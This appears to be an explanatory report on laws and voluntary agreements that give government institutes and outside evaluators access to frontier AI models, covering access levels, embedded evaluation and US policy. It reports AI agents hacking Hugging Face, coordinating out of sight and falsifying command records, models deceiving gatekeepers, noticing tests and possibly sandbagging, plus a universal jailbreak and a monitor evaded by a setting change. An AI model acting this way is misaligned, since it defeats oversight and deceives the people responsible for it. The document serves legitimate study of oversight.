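# Laws that require AI companies to give government institutes and outside evaluators access to their models

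## Who tests AI models, and how outsiders came to be involved

An access mandate legally requires an AI company to let certain outsiders use or inspect its models, with a penalty if the company refuses. The outsider may be a public body, such as the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), or a private organisation chosen by a statute or a regulator. European Union law already includes such a mandate. In the United States and the United Kingdom, government testers see new models largely because the companies that train them agree to it.

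### Frontier models and evaluations

The models tested are the most capable of their time. Shortly before the first international summit on AI safety, the UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) defined frontier AI as "highly capable general-purpose AI models" that match or exceed the abilities of the most advanced models of the day. "General-purpose" means that one model can write software, answer a medical question and draft a contract. Anthropic's Fable 5, which came out in June 2026, is an example. As the technology advances, a model can stop meeting this definition without changing. Legislators need a firmer definition, which they usually base on the amount of computation used in training, tested capability or the developer's size.

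Developers train a model by adjusting a vast set of numbers, the model weights, until it performs well, rather than by programming each ability directly. They learn much of what it can do only afterwards. The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) attributes part of the danger to capabilities that "are not fully understood and are therefore hard to predict". Models therefore need evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do, how it tends to behave, or how well its safeguards hold.

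METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, California, runs a well-known capability test. Its staff collect software tasks, time skilled people on them, and give a model the same tasks. The score is the length of task, measured in human working time, that the model completes half the time. The best public model of March 2025 scored about fifty minutes, and top scores have risen steeply since. Such scores depend on test conditions. Researchers at the AI Security Institute have shown that the measured capability of an agent (a model that acts on its own over many steps) changes when testers raise the limit on the computing power it may use.

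Behaviour tests examine how a model acts when it has a goal and some freedom to pursue it. Testers typically place the model in a closed-off computer system, give it tools, and read the record of every step it took. According to the British newspaper Eastern Eye, UK AISI has found models that attempted cyber attacks, created fake online identities, deceived human gatekeepers and hid malicious files.

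Safeguards are measures that make a model refuse dangerous requests or that block its answers, and a safeguard test is an attempt to get past them. In July 2026, UK AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), jointly tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. They reported that its "safeguards did not prevent it from attempting cyber exploit development". US congressman Ro Khanna (2026) quoted this finding in a letter to the Commerce Department. An exploit is code that uses a software flaw to break into a system.

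Capability tests estimate the most harm a model could do in the wrong hands, and safeguard tests measure how much of the model's capability an ordinary user can reach. Behaviour tests matter even when every user means well. A tester who wants to measure a model's full capability would like a copy that does not refuse requests, and only the developer can supply one.

### Why the developer decides

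Some developers publish their model weights, so anyone can download and run the model. CAISI did not need the consent of the Chinese company Z.ai to assess GLM-5.2, which Z.ai had released with open weights in June 2026. The leading American companies mostly keep their weights on their own servers, and customers use the models over the internet. Before release, nobody outside the company can run the model unless the company gives them access. The model is also the company's property, and much of how it works is a trade secret, so outsiders have no right to see it unless a statute gives them one.

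AI companies have long given a few outsiders access to their models on the companies' own terms. In 2019 OpenAI released GPT-2, a model far weaker than today's, in stages and shared versions with chosen partners, setting a precedent for the phased releases that are now common. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes the present standards for access as fragmented, with each company setting them ad hoc for each group of outsiders. The analysis also covers cybersecurity specialists who receive early access so that they can find and repair flaws in their own systems. Their work has little to do with testing because they use the model as a tool, whereas evaluators judge the model and may reach conclusions that its developer would prefer not to hear.

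### The institutes, the evaluators and the auditors

Public institutes are taxpayer-funded government bodies. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is the largest of those described here. It tests models before and after release, advises ministers and allied governments, and funds research into remedies. It reports funding of £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff, and HM Treasury promised another £120 million in October 2026 (*Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI*, 2026). In its first year, when it was called the AI Safety Institute, it evaluated 16 models and worked with companies including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. It cannot approve or ban a model.

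CAISI belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the US Commerce Department, and has about $10 million a year. It focuses on national security risks, especially cyber attacks and biological and chemical weapons, and also assesses foreign models. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations under voluntary agreements with developers, some of them on models that were still unreleased, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

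The EU AI Office, which the EU budget funds, is the part of the European Commission that enforces the EU's AI Act against the makers of general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and require the developer to provide access. RUSI observes that companies are reluctant to open their models to it because it is a regulator. They more readily give access to the British and American institutes, which cannot punish anyone.

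Private evaluators do similar technical work without any public authority. METR focuses on how much an AI agent can do unaided. It is funded by donations and says it takes no payment from developers for its evaluations, though it has accepted free use of their models. Apollo Research, which began in London in 2023 with philanthropic grants, specialises in testing whether models deceive people. Its researchers set up situations in which a model could reach its goal by misleading the people in charge, and observe whether it does.

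Commercial auditors mainly check whether a developer follows its written safety procedures and whether its records support its public statements. They are often accountancy or certification firms, and the company under audit usually pays them. In January 2025, for example, Anthropic announced that Schellman, an American certification firm, had certified its management of AI against the international standard ISO 42001. Such a certificate is evidence about how a company runs itself, but it does not show whether a particular model can help someone build a weapon.

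### From Bletchley to Seoul

Outside testing began as a private arrangement. Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it let a small team at the Alignment Research Center, a Californian non-profit, test early versions of the model. That team later became METR. Governments became involved that autumn, when the UK hosted the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November.

The EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration. They agreed that developers of frontier AI have a "particularly strong responsibility" for its safety, which includes testing it. On the summit's second day, a smaller group met to discuss testing. It included the EU, ten countries (but not China) and companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. According to the chair's record of that session, the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023),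 governments recognised "their increasing role for seeing that external evaluations are undertaken" on models from their own countries. Testing was to take place both before and after release.

The record described plans and shared ambitions, left each government to act under its own law, and did not require any company to hand over anything. Officials made stronger claims when they summed up the summit. In a press release, the UK government announced a move away from leaving responsibility for judging safety "solely with the companies", and in the chair's summary of the whole event it reported agreement on "state-led testing of the next generation of models before they are released". Much of the later argument about mandates concerns the gap between the record and these claims, because a government cannot lead the testing of a model it has no right to access.

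The United Kingdom launched its AI Safety Institute at the summit it hosted in November 2023. The institute's first task was to prepare to test the models due in 2024. In the same week, the US Department of Commerce announced the US AI Safety Institute, which would develop standards for testing and provide places for researchers to test models.

The companies made their own promises at the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024. Sixteen signed at the outset, including Zhipu (now Z.ai) from China and G42 from the United Arab Emirates. In the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), they promised to publish safety frameworks, assess severe risks before release, and not release a model if they could not bring its risks below thresholds set in advance. Their promises on outside testing were much weaker. Their risk assessments "should" consider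 external evaluations "as appropriate", whether from independent evaluators or from their home governments. They also promised to explain "how, if at all," outsiders took part in assessing the risks, which a company could do by saying that none had.

Also in 2024, the new institutes formed an international network, which now has ten members, including Kenya, Singapore, the EU and the United States.

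### From safety to security

The word "safety" then began to disappear from the institutes' names. On 14 February 2025 the British institute became the AI Security Institute. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* linked the new name to chemical and biological weapons, cyber attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and added that the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". Peter Kyle, the minister responsible, said that the institute's work would not change. Its chair, Ian Hogarth, said that the focus had been on security from the start. The subjects tested in the first year largely support Hogarth's claim, since they included cyber attacks and chemical and biological misuse, though they also included the impact of AI on society. In July 2026 responsibility for the institute moved to the Cabinet Office, the department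 that supports the prime minister.

The American change, in June 2025, was more openly political. In the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, Lutnick complained of censorship and regulation under the guise of national security, and announced that the AI Safety Institute would become CAISI. Its new duties included making voluntary agreements with developers and representing American interests against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. The second duty makes CAISI a likely opponent of other countries' access mandates.

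The centre was renamed again in autumn 2026. President Donald Trump signed an order on 29 September requiring federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence"; the Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’* includes the text. By 12 October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) was calling the body the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. The list of duties in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* is almost word for word the one from 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI". Below, CAISI, still the more familiar abbreviation, refers to the centre under either name.

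The international network has also dropped "safety" from its name and is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (AI Security Institute, *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement*, 2026). Canada and Singapore still have AI Safety Institutes. RUSI calls the wider trend securitisation, in which officials recast a subject as an urgent threat and a smaller circle then decides about it with less public debate. This matters for access laws because a tester with a legal right of access follows its own priorities. UK AISI would test whether a model helps with weapons and cyber attacks, and would leave discriminatory answers to others.

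Governments have shown that they can shut off a model. On 12 June 2026 Lutnick ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, and Anthropic suspended access for all its customers because sorting them would have been difficult. But this power doesn't give government testers access to unreleased models. Car safety is a useful comparison, which ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) also makes. The US road safety agency crash-tests cars, publishes the results and sets national standards. It can buy the cars from a dealer, whereas testers can get an unreleased AI model only with the developer's permission or under a law that requires access. The open question is whether the law should require access and, if so, who should get it: a public institute, a regulator, a private evaluator on an official list, or an auditor whom the developer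 hires.

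## What "access to a model" can mean

"Access to a model" can mean a customer account, a copy of the model's weights, or a desk in the developer's office with a company laptop. A customer account shows an evaluator roughly what any customer sees, while a desk in the office gives access to the developer's records, staff and unreleased systems. There are several other forms in between, and a legislator who wants a particular question answered has to require one that lets evaluators answer it.

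### Testing from the outside

The public interface shows what an ordinary user can get out of a model. An evaluator needs no special permission to use it once the model is on sale, but by then customers can already use any dangerous ability the model has. The developer's safeguards also hide how much the model could do without them. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) points out that limits on the number of requests may leave a tester with too few results to support a statistical conclusion.

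Early access to the same interface solves the timing problem if the evaluator gets the version that customers will use. In April 2026, UK AISI tested the safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and, after six hours of expert effort, found a universal jailbreak, a single method that defeats the safeguards across many requests. OpenAI said it had dealt with the problem and that its own tests confirmed this. But according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), UK AISI could not properly test the final configuration, so outsiders had to rely on OpenAI's claim that the fix worked.

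Higher query limits matter most for rare behaviour. Suppose a model does something harmful once in every 1,000 runs on average. An evaluator allowed 300 runs has about a 26% chance (1 − 0.999^300) of seeing this at least once, and so will probably report that nothing went wrong. With 3,000 runs, the chance rises to about 95%. As a rule of thumb, a 95% chance of seeing a behaviour takes about three times as many runs as the average gap between occurrences, so a one-in-10,000 behaviour requires about 30,000 runs. Customers may run a popular model millions of times a day, so even the one-in-10,000 behaviour would occur hundreds of times a day.

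The calculation assumes that the runs are independent, each with the same one-in-1,000 chance of producing the behaviour, and that the evaluator will recognise the behaviour when it appears. In real tests, the runs are often not independent. If a model always misbehaves on one prompt in 1,000 and never on the others, an evaluator who runs ten prompts 300 times each has only about a 1% chance of finding the problem, because the 3,000 runs amount to ten tries. Allowing more runs helps only if the evaluator also varies the tests.

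Access to a version with reduced safeguards lets evaluators test what the model could do for someone who got past its defences. Developers can supply a "helpful-only" version, which they have not trained to refuse harmful requests, and can switch off the classifiers, separate programs that screen prompts and answers. If the model still doesn't help with a weapon, the evaluator can then tell whether it is refusing or lacks the ability. Comparing this version with the safeguarded one also shows how much protection the safeguards add. However, a dishonest evaluator could use the unguarded version for a real cyber attack.

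Many current models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and developers often hide this reasoning from customers. An evaluator who can read it may learn why a model failed a task, such as whether it tried and fell short or held back. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) cites a METR experiment in which monitors that could read a model's reasoning had an average catch rate of 80%, against 52% for monitors that could not. Written reasoning may become a weaker guide, though. OpenAI and UK AISI found that GPT-6 Astra was substantially better than GPT-5.6 at completing tasks without written reasoning, and better at controlling what it wrote.

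### Looking inside the model

All the forms of access described so far are black-box access in Charnock and colleagues' terms, because the evaluator sees only the model's inputs and outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal signals and the ability to train the model further. White-box access gives the evaluator full access to the model's internal workings. Other writers use "grey-box" more loosely, to include access to versions of the model with fewer safeguards.

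Further training, or fine-tuning, lets an evaluator test whether a model has a dangerous ability that it doesn't normally show. A model may answer a question about pathogens badly because nobody has trained it to answer well, and a modest amount of extra training on the right examples may bring the ability out. Testing the model after fine-tuning therefore gives a more reliable estimate of the worst it could do. This matters especially when customers can fine-tune the model themselves or download its weights, because they can then do the same training without oversight.

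Some internal signals greatly reduce the number of runs an evaluator needs. Before a language model produces each piece of text, it assigns a probability to every possible next piece, and an evaluator with grey-box access can read these probabilities. If a test question has a one-word answer and the model gives the harmful answer a probability of 0.001, the evaluator can read that probability from a single query, whereas estimating it by repeated sampling would take thousands of runs. The reduction is smaller when the behaviour depends on hundreds of successive choices, as it does when an agent works on a long task.

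With white-box access, the evaluator can also read the model's activations (the numbers that pass through it while it works) and its gradients (which show how small changes inside the model would alter its output). Researchers look for signs of dishonesty in the activations, and they can alter the model's internal numbers directly instead of searching for a prompt that has the same effect. White-box access offers the best chance of finding a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes the model's behaviour, because a tester is unlikely to type the trigger by chance. Most of the evidence for these methods comes from open-weight models.

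A developer can give an evaluator white-box access through an interface that lets them read activations while the weights stay on the developer's servers. This removes the simplest way to steal the model. Some risk remains, because a skilled outsider can work out parts of the model's design even from the probabilities it assigns to the next piece of text.

### Records, staff and unreleased models

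Access to a model can include its deployment logs, which record what it did in real use rather than in tests. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI gave a large collection of these logs to three outsiders from METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit concerned with humans losing control of AI. They were investigating how OpenAI's agents had spent several days hacking Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how the agents coordinated on an unsanctioned message board.

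The team had about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message-board entries, and its AI-assisted analysis used roughly $400,000 of computing credits. About 10% of the agents' activity was missing from the transcripts, and in about 7% of the transcripts the team reviewed, agents had used techniques that made the recorded commands differ from what they had done. Checking such records requires comparing them with data from the computers themselves, which OpenAI did not let the team access directly.

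Training information helps an evaluator work out what a model may have learned and whether its training rewarded the wrong things. It can range from a list of excluded topics to the full composition of the data, the training tasks, the reward signals, and checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved along the way. Apollo Research argues that outsiders should examine all the later stages of training, because testing the finished model will not be enough to detect scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own goal. Evidence from OpenAI's o3 supports this concern. During one stage of its training, the rate at which it remarked that it might be in a test rose from 2% to over 20%. A model might later stop making such remarks but still notice when it is being tested, and someone who tested only the final version would have no reason to suspect this.

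The Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, cites METR's earlier test of o3 as an example of an evaluator having too little information. METR warned that its set-up was "not robust to sandbagging by the model", meaning deliberate underperformance, and that it knew little about the model beyond what it could observe. Checkpoints would be fairly easy to provide, because a developer can offer them through the same kind of interface as a finished model, and the tests can run during training without delaying a release.

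Interviews with staff can reveal facts that nobody has written down. UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* calls for regular technical discussions with the people at the company who know the model best, covering its capabilities, planned safeguards and internal test results. Evaluators can also compare the official account with what engineers tell them. Interviews work only if staff feel free to talk. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three employees in the autumn, saying they had violated its policies on sensitive company information. Two of them believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. One, Mikita Balesni, says that former colleagues are now afraid to speak.

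Finally, a developer may use a model inside the company for months before releasing it, or never release it. Apollo Research notes that such internal deployment may begin before anyone has assessed the model thoroughly, and that the model may have permission to change code and run commands on important systems. The agents that hacked Hugging Face were internal models undergoing internal tests. If a law had given evaluators access to those models only when the developer planned to release them, the access would have come too late.

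### Three levels of access

In 2024, Stephen Casper and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that evaluators need access to more than a model's outputs. They wrote that sampling outputs cannot cover all possible inputs, depends heavily on the tester's skill with prompts, and is unreliable for finding jailbreaks and backdoors. They also pointed out that deeper access need not endanger the model's weights, since evaluators could work through a controlled interface or on the developer's premises.

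The EU's 2025 General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers may sign to show how they will meet their duties under the AI Act, is vaguer. It calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators without listing what that includes. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues tried to define appropriate access. They described access along three dimensions (model access, information about the model, and time) and combined these into three levels, AL1 to AL3, each of which includes everything in the one before.

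| | AL1 | AL2 adds | AL3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model access | Black-box access to checkpoints and a helpful-only version; visible reasoning; classifiers on or off | Fine-tuning; control over how the model picks its words; probabilities; classifier responses | Activations and gradients; fine-tuning towards any goal the evaluator sets; direct access to classifiers |
| Information | Topics excluded from the training data; standing instructions to the model; statements about internal tests; how the safety filters work and perform | Configuration of tools and settings; detailed methods of internal tests | Detailed contents of the training data; full internal reports and transcripts |
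| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
| Suggested use | Minor updates or low systemic risk | Significant jumps in capability | Step-changes in capability, or a release that depends on the result |
| Matching standard in the Code | "best practice" | "the state of the art" | "more innovative" |

Deeper access to a model produces more accurate results but gives an evaluator more chances to copy the design or tamper with the model. More information helps the evaluator interpret results and check the company's claims, but a leak could help rivals and attackers. More time lets evaluators build tests specific to the model and repeat the ones that failed, but it takes up the developer's staff time and may delay the release. The model may also change during a longer evaluation, so that evaluators test a different version from the one customers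 get.

Strong access in one dimension can only partly make up for weak access in another. A complete description of the training data will not reveal a backdoor that only white-box methods can find, and a hundred documents are of little use to a team with three days to read them. But evaluators who can see the model's output probabilities need fewer runs to get reliable figures, which partly makes up for a short test.

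Charnock and colleagues expect AL1 to reveal only obvious vulnerabilities, but it is still more than some evaluators were getting. Outside teams had about a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, while the Code treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. The match between the levels and the Code is Charnock and colleagues' own interpretation, based on what companies have made public, and they say it will need revision. It does not bind the AI Office, so a developer that offers AL1 cannot assume it has complied.

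Since 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic have given UK AISI and CAISI details of their safeguards, including known weaknesses. Charnock and colleagues think every frontier developer could provide AL2. In January 2026, they knew of no outside evaluator that had tried white-box access on a closed model. In November 2026, OpenAI agreed to let Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, analyse those of OpenAI's models.

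The debate over access has also changed since 2024, when it mostly concerned hidden abilities and jailbreaks. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) accepts black-box tests as a first check but calls for deeper access in evaluations of deception, because a model that notices it is being tested may behave well until the test ends. Some of the newest risks also depend on more than the model. Whether a developer would catch a misbehaving agent depends on the monitoring software, the access permissions and the people who read the alerts, and an evaluator could have all of the model's weights without learning anything about these safeguards.

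### Embedded evaluation

In embedded evaluation, the fullest form of access yet tried, independent evaluators get employee-like access to a developer's internal models, systems, staff and documents over an extended period, usually while working in its offices. The EU may come to require something similar by law. Draft rules, which the Future of Life Institute welcomed, would let the European Commission obtain every level of access that a developer gives its own employees.

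The first trial took place in early 2026, when one METR researcher spent three weeks at Anthropic attacking part of the system that monitors its internal agents. Changing a single setting could make an agent's activity look like another kind of traffic and so escape monitoring, a flaw METR described as "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. The system also missed the work of subagents, which are helpers that an agent starts for itself, and Anthropic fixed this within a day of hearing about it. Simple jailbreaks reliably got past the monitors. One researcher's three-week visit to a company that had invited the scrutiny is weak evidence of how other developers would fare, but it shows that the method can find faults that remote tests would miss.

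Interest in evaluator access grew quickly after the Hugging Face incident. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised evaluators ongoing access, and OpenAI's Sam Altman then promised employee-like access. Several documents later described what such access should involve.

Charnock and colleagues, most of whom work at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research institute, provide the most detailed proposal. The AI Evaluator Forum, which had already written a standard for outside evaluations, published a letter on minimum conditions. According to the GovAI paper's summary of these conditions, evaluators should have the final say over their own reports, disclose and manage any conflicts of interest, and have no large business ties to the developer or pay that depends on their findings. Apollo Research published its *Principles for Embedded Evaluations*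 on 30 September. Its blog summary describes a framework in which evaluators test specific claims and report publicly.

On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The table compares some of the terms agreed so far with GovAI's proposal.

| Arrangement | Duration | Scope | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal by Charnock and colleagues | Continuous, with extra investigations after serious incidents | At least the monitoring of internal agents, the security controls on them, and the alignment of models | Detailed reports at least quarterly; the developer may remove only sensitive information |
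| METR at Anthropic, early 2026 | Three weeks, one evaluator | Part of the monitoring of internal agents | Public report; a later METR report left out some context without marking each omission |
| METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI, summer 2026 | Six days, three evaluators | Agents' behaviour in one incident | Public report; OpenAI could remove non-public information, apart from an agreed description of the terms |
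| Apollo Research at OpenAI, agreed November 2026 | Four months, six evaluators | Four claims about models working covertly against their developer | Two reports; OpenAI may not ask for removals just because a finding is unfavourable |
| Transluce at OpenAI, agreed November 2026 | Six weeks | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | No public results on internal-only models |

The GovAI paper favours a permanent presence because developers keep changing their models, tools and monitoring, so the findings of a short visit soon go out of date. As precedents, it cites the US nuclear regulator, which stations at least two resident inspectors at each power plant, and American slaughterhouses, which cannot operate without a federal inspector on site. A fixed period makes costs easier to predict, but it can end before the evaluators have understood what they are examining. The visit to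 OpenAI in the summer of 2026 was due to last two days and took six.

Organizations and researchers also disagree about whether assessments should look beyond a company's claims. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), the developers' industry body, describes third-party assessment largely as a way to confirm a company's own evaluations and claims. Apollo Research also works from claims, which lets both sides identify the evidence that bears on a statement such as "training did not incentivize subversion" and lets the public see whether the statement held up. But a risk that nobody has made a claim about may go unexamined. Charnock and colleagues therefore want assessments to go beyond their minimum areas, so that evaluators can find problems that nobody had thought to list.

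OpenAI's agreements are narrower than that. METR's first assessment under them covers misaligned behaviour in a single large training run, which OpenAI acknowledges is "less expansive" than METR's proposal. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but says the arrangements fall well short of Altman's promise. The evaluators cannot read OpenAI's internal messages and may speak only to certain people, and none of the four assessments checks whether the company follows its own safety commitments. The three dismissed researchers also regard the agreements as a retreat. OpenAI calls this the first phase and has already agreed with Transluce to aim for a longer follow-up with broader access in early 2027.

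Refusals are the hardest term to settle in advance because evaluators cannot know what they will need until they begin. Charnock and colleagues propose that developers grant requests for relevant information by default and give the evaluator a specific reason for any refusal, but no one outside the contract decides whether the reason is good. Under Apollo Research's agreement with OpenAI, Apollo may publish what it learned from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how it limits Apollo's conclusions.

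Even publication terms that look generous can leave readers unable to judge a report. Under the same agreement, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, so a critical finding could appear without its support. By contrast, the rules of SecureBio, which assesses biological risks, do not let developers redact results to hide unfavourable findings. The GovAI paper also considers an exit clause that would let a developer block publication of the findings but not of the fact that a review took place. Such a clause might persuade reluctant companies to take part, but the reports it suppressed would be the ones the public most needed, and the paper recommends that developers have no power to block publication.

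The EU's AI Office has not yet chosen among these terms. On 27 November 2026 it invited proposals for an online workshop in January 2027. The European Commission's *Call for participants* lists the GovAI paper, the AI Evaluator Forum's letter and Apollo Research's principles as examples. Its questions cover how long embedded evaluations should last, how to resolve disputes over scope, whether evaluators may publish which access a developer refused, and how long a developer may delay a report. The workshop could have consequences under existing rules because it aims to establish the state of the art in embedded evaluation, which the Code uses as one measure of appropriate access.

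### Keeping embedded evaluators independent

Working closely with a developer makes an embedded evaluator more useful, but it can also make them less critical. After a year of sharing an office with the developer's staff, an evaluator may see the company's problems as its staff do, hope for a job there, or soften a report to keep the arrangement going. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes an imbalance of power between evaluators and the companies they assess, even when they don't share an office.

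Two of the proposed safeguards, rotation and cooling-off periods, come from older forms of inspection. Rotation replaces team members at intervals so that nobody grows too familiar with the company. However, new members must learn its systems from the beginning, and the evaluator needs enough qualified people to take turns. A cooling-off period bars evaluators from joining the developer for some time after they leave, so that they have less reason to please a future employer. In the United States, certain senior bank examiners must wait a year before accepting paid work from an institution they have supervised. A similar bar on joining the developer's competitors is meant to protect trade secrets. Either bar makes the job less attractive in a field already short of experts, and Charnock and colleagues think it impractical to exclude everyone with past ties to a developer. They put more weight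 on disclosing conflicts of interest, and where rotation is impossible they suggest having the evaluators' off-site colleagues review the findings.

These rules restrain individuals but do less about an organisation whose interests are tied to the developer's. Goodfire's assessment is meant mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and thezvi says it looks much like contract work. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned the idea down. Rotating Goodfire's staff would not change that relationship. The AI Evaluator Forum's condition on commercial ties is meant to address this problem, but someone would still have to decide which ties are significant. The AI Office lists rotation and cooling-off periods as possible topics for its workshop, and it also asks whether a regulator should grade the evaluators.

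## What makes access compulsory

Anthropic and OpenAI were free to refuse the agreements that let METR and Apollo Research inside. Under an access mandate, a developer that refuses faces a penalty. Many rules about outside testing stop short of this, and five questions help to place them:

1. Who must open a model? A rule may cover every developer above some level of computing power or revenue, or a single company.
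2. To whom? It may be a public institute, a regulator, a licensed private evaluator or any outsider the developer likes.
3. What must the developer open? If a law requires only "access", a developer can argue that a customer account is enough.
4. When? The duty may begin at public release, some weeks before it, or when the company starts using the model internally.
5. What follows from a refusal, and what follows from a bad result? A law may fine a company for refusing a test and still let it release a model that did badly in one.

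The table orders the main forms of access by how little room they leave a developer to say no, starting with the weakest.

| Form | What it involves | If the developer refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Private agreement | Developer and evaluator settle the terms between themselves | No legal consequence |
| Voluntary government framework | A government offers standing terms, and developers decide whether to join | No legal consequence |
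| Condition or presumption | Access is the price of a government contract, or an accepted way to show compliance with a wider duty | The developer loses the contract, or must show compliance another way |
| Duty to hire an evaluator | The developer must obtain an outside assessment, usually from a firm it picks | Penalty |
| Public power to demand access | An authority may require access when it chooses to | Penalty, once the authority has asked |
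| Compulsory submission before release | Testers receive every covered model before launch, but the launch can go ahead whatever they find | Penalty |
| Release gate | The developer may not launch until a review is finished or passed | The model stays unreleased |

Illinois's audit law requires developers to hire an evaluator. Such a duty makes access compulsory only if the developer must also give the evaluator the model, since an auditor could do the whole job from documents. Making access a condition of a contract is a borderline case. The developer may lawfully refuse, but losing a large enough contract could hurt it more than a fine.

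A stronger legal duty to give access does not always mean that evaluators learn more. METR found a well-hidden flaw in Anthropic's monitoring under a private agreement, and a compulsory test through the public interface would probably have missed it. A law can also let the government stop a dangerous model without requiring a decision before release. Under the FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US Congress, licensed private assessors called independent verification organisations (IVOs) would report any imminent catastrophic risk to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours, and the Secretary could then suspend the model. Sexton (2026) objects in *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, that the bill never requires anyone to decide before release whether to block the model.

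### Executive Order 14409

The US government's main arrangement for testing unreleased models is a voluntary framework. President Trump ordered it on 2 June 2026 in Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at hacking. The director of the National Security Agency uses this process to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Agencies had the same 60 days to design the framework, through which developers could ask whether a model qualifies and give the government access to it.

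The access lasts for up to 30 days before the developer gives the model to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. This period may end well before the public release, although news reports often describe it as 30 days before release. Thirty calendar days contain about 21 working days, roughly the 20 that the EU's Code of Practice treats as appropriate for most evaluations. However, 30 days is the maximum, and the order sets no minimum.

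A draft from May allowed up to 90 days, according to the lobbying firm BGR Group, and some in the industry wanted 14. Trump was due to sign it on 21 May but called off the signing, reportedly after David Sacks, his former AI adviser, raised concerns. BGR's Sean Cooksey, a former counsel to Vice President JD Vance, considered the cut a minor win for the industry in an otherwise almost unchanged document. He added that companies still feared the voluntary system would later become mandatory.

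The order itself does not make access compulsory. It names the federal government as the recipient and sets a time limit, but it does not define "access" beyond requiring protection for secrets, and it sets no penalty for a refusal or a bad result. It also states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". However, another clause preserves agencies' existing legal authority, and ten days after the order the Commerce Department used its power over exports against Anthropic.

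Cooksey's fear has some basis. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) says the order is voluntary in form but points to what it sets up, including the classified benchmarks and the review period. If Congress later wanted to make submission compulsory, the testers and the definition of a covered model would already exist, and it would need to add only the duty to submit and a penalty. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that the voluntary system could leave gaps if major developers decline to take part, the criteria cover too few models, or the review is too short to find the risks.

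*Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that leading companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia, agreed to the finished framework at the White House on 4 August. The administration showed the terms only to participants, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026), and had still not published them by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The public therefore cannot tell what access the companies agreed to give, or whether they would face consequences for leaving the framework. The benchmark is classified, so developers outside the framework cannot work out for themselves whether their models are covered.

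A second voluntary arrangement followed on 29 September, when several companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They promised four layers of control, including checks by third-party auditors. The accord has no formal enforcement mechanism, and Trump called it "morally binding", according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that six companies have since agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. The deadline will make it easier to notice if a company breaks its promise, but the company would still face no penalty.

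### The order that took Fable 5 offline

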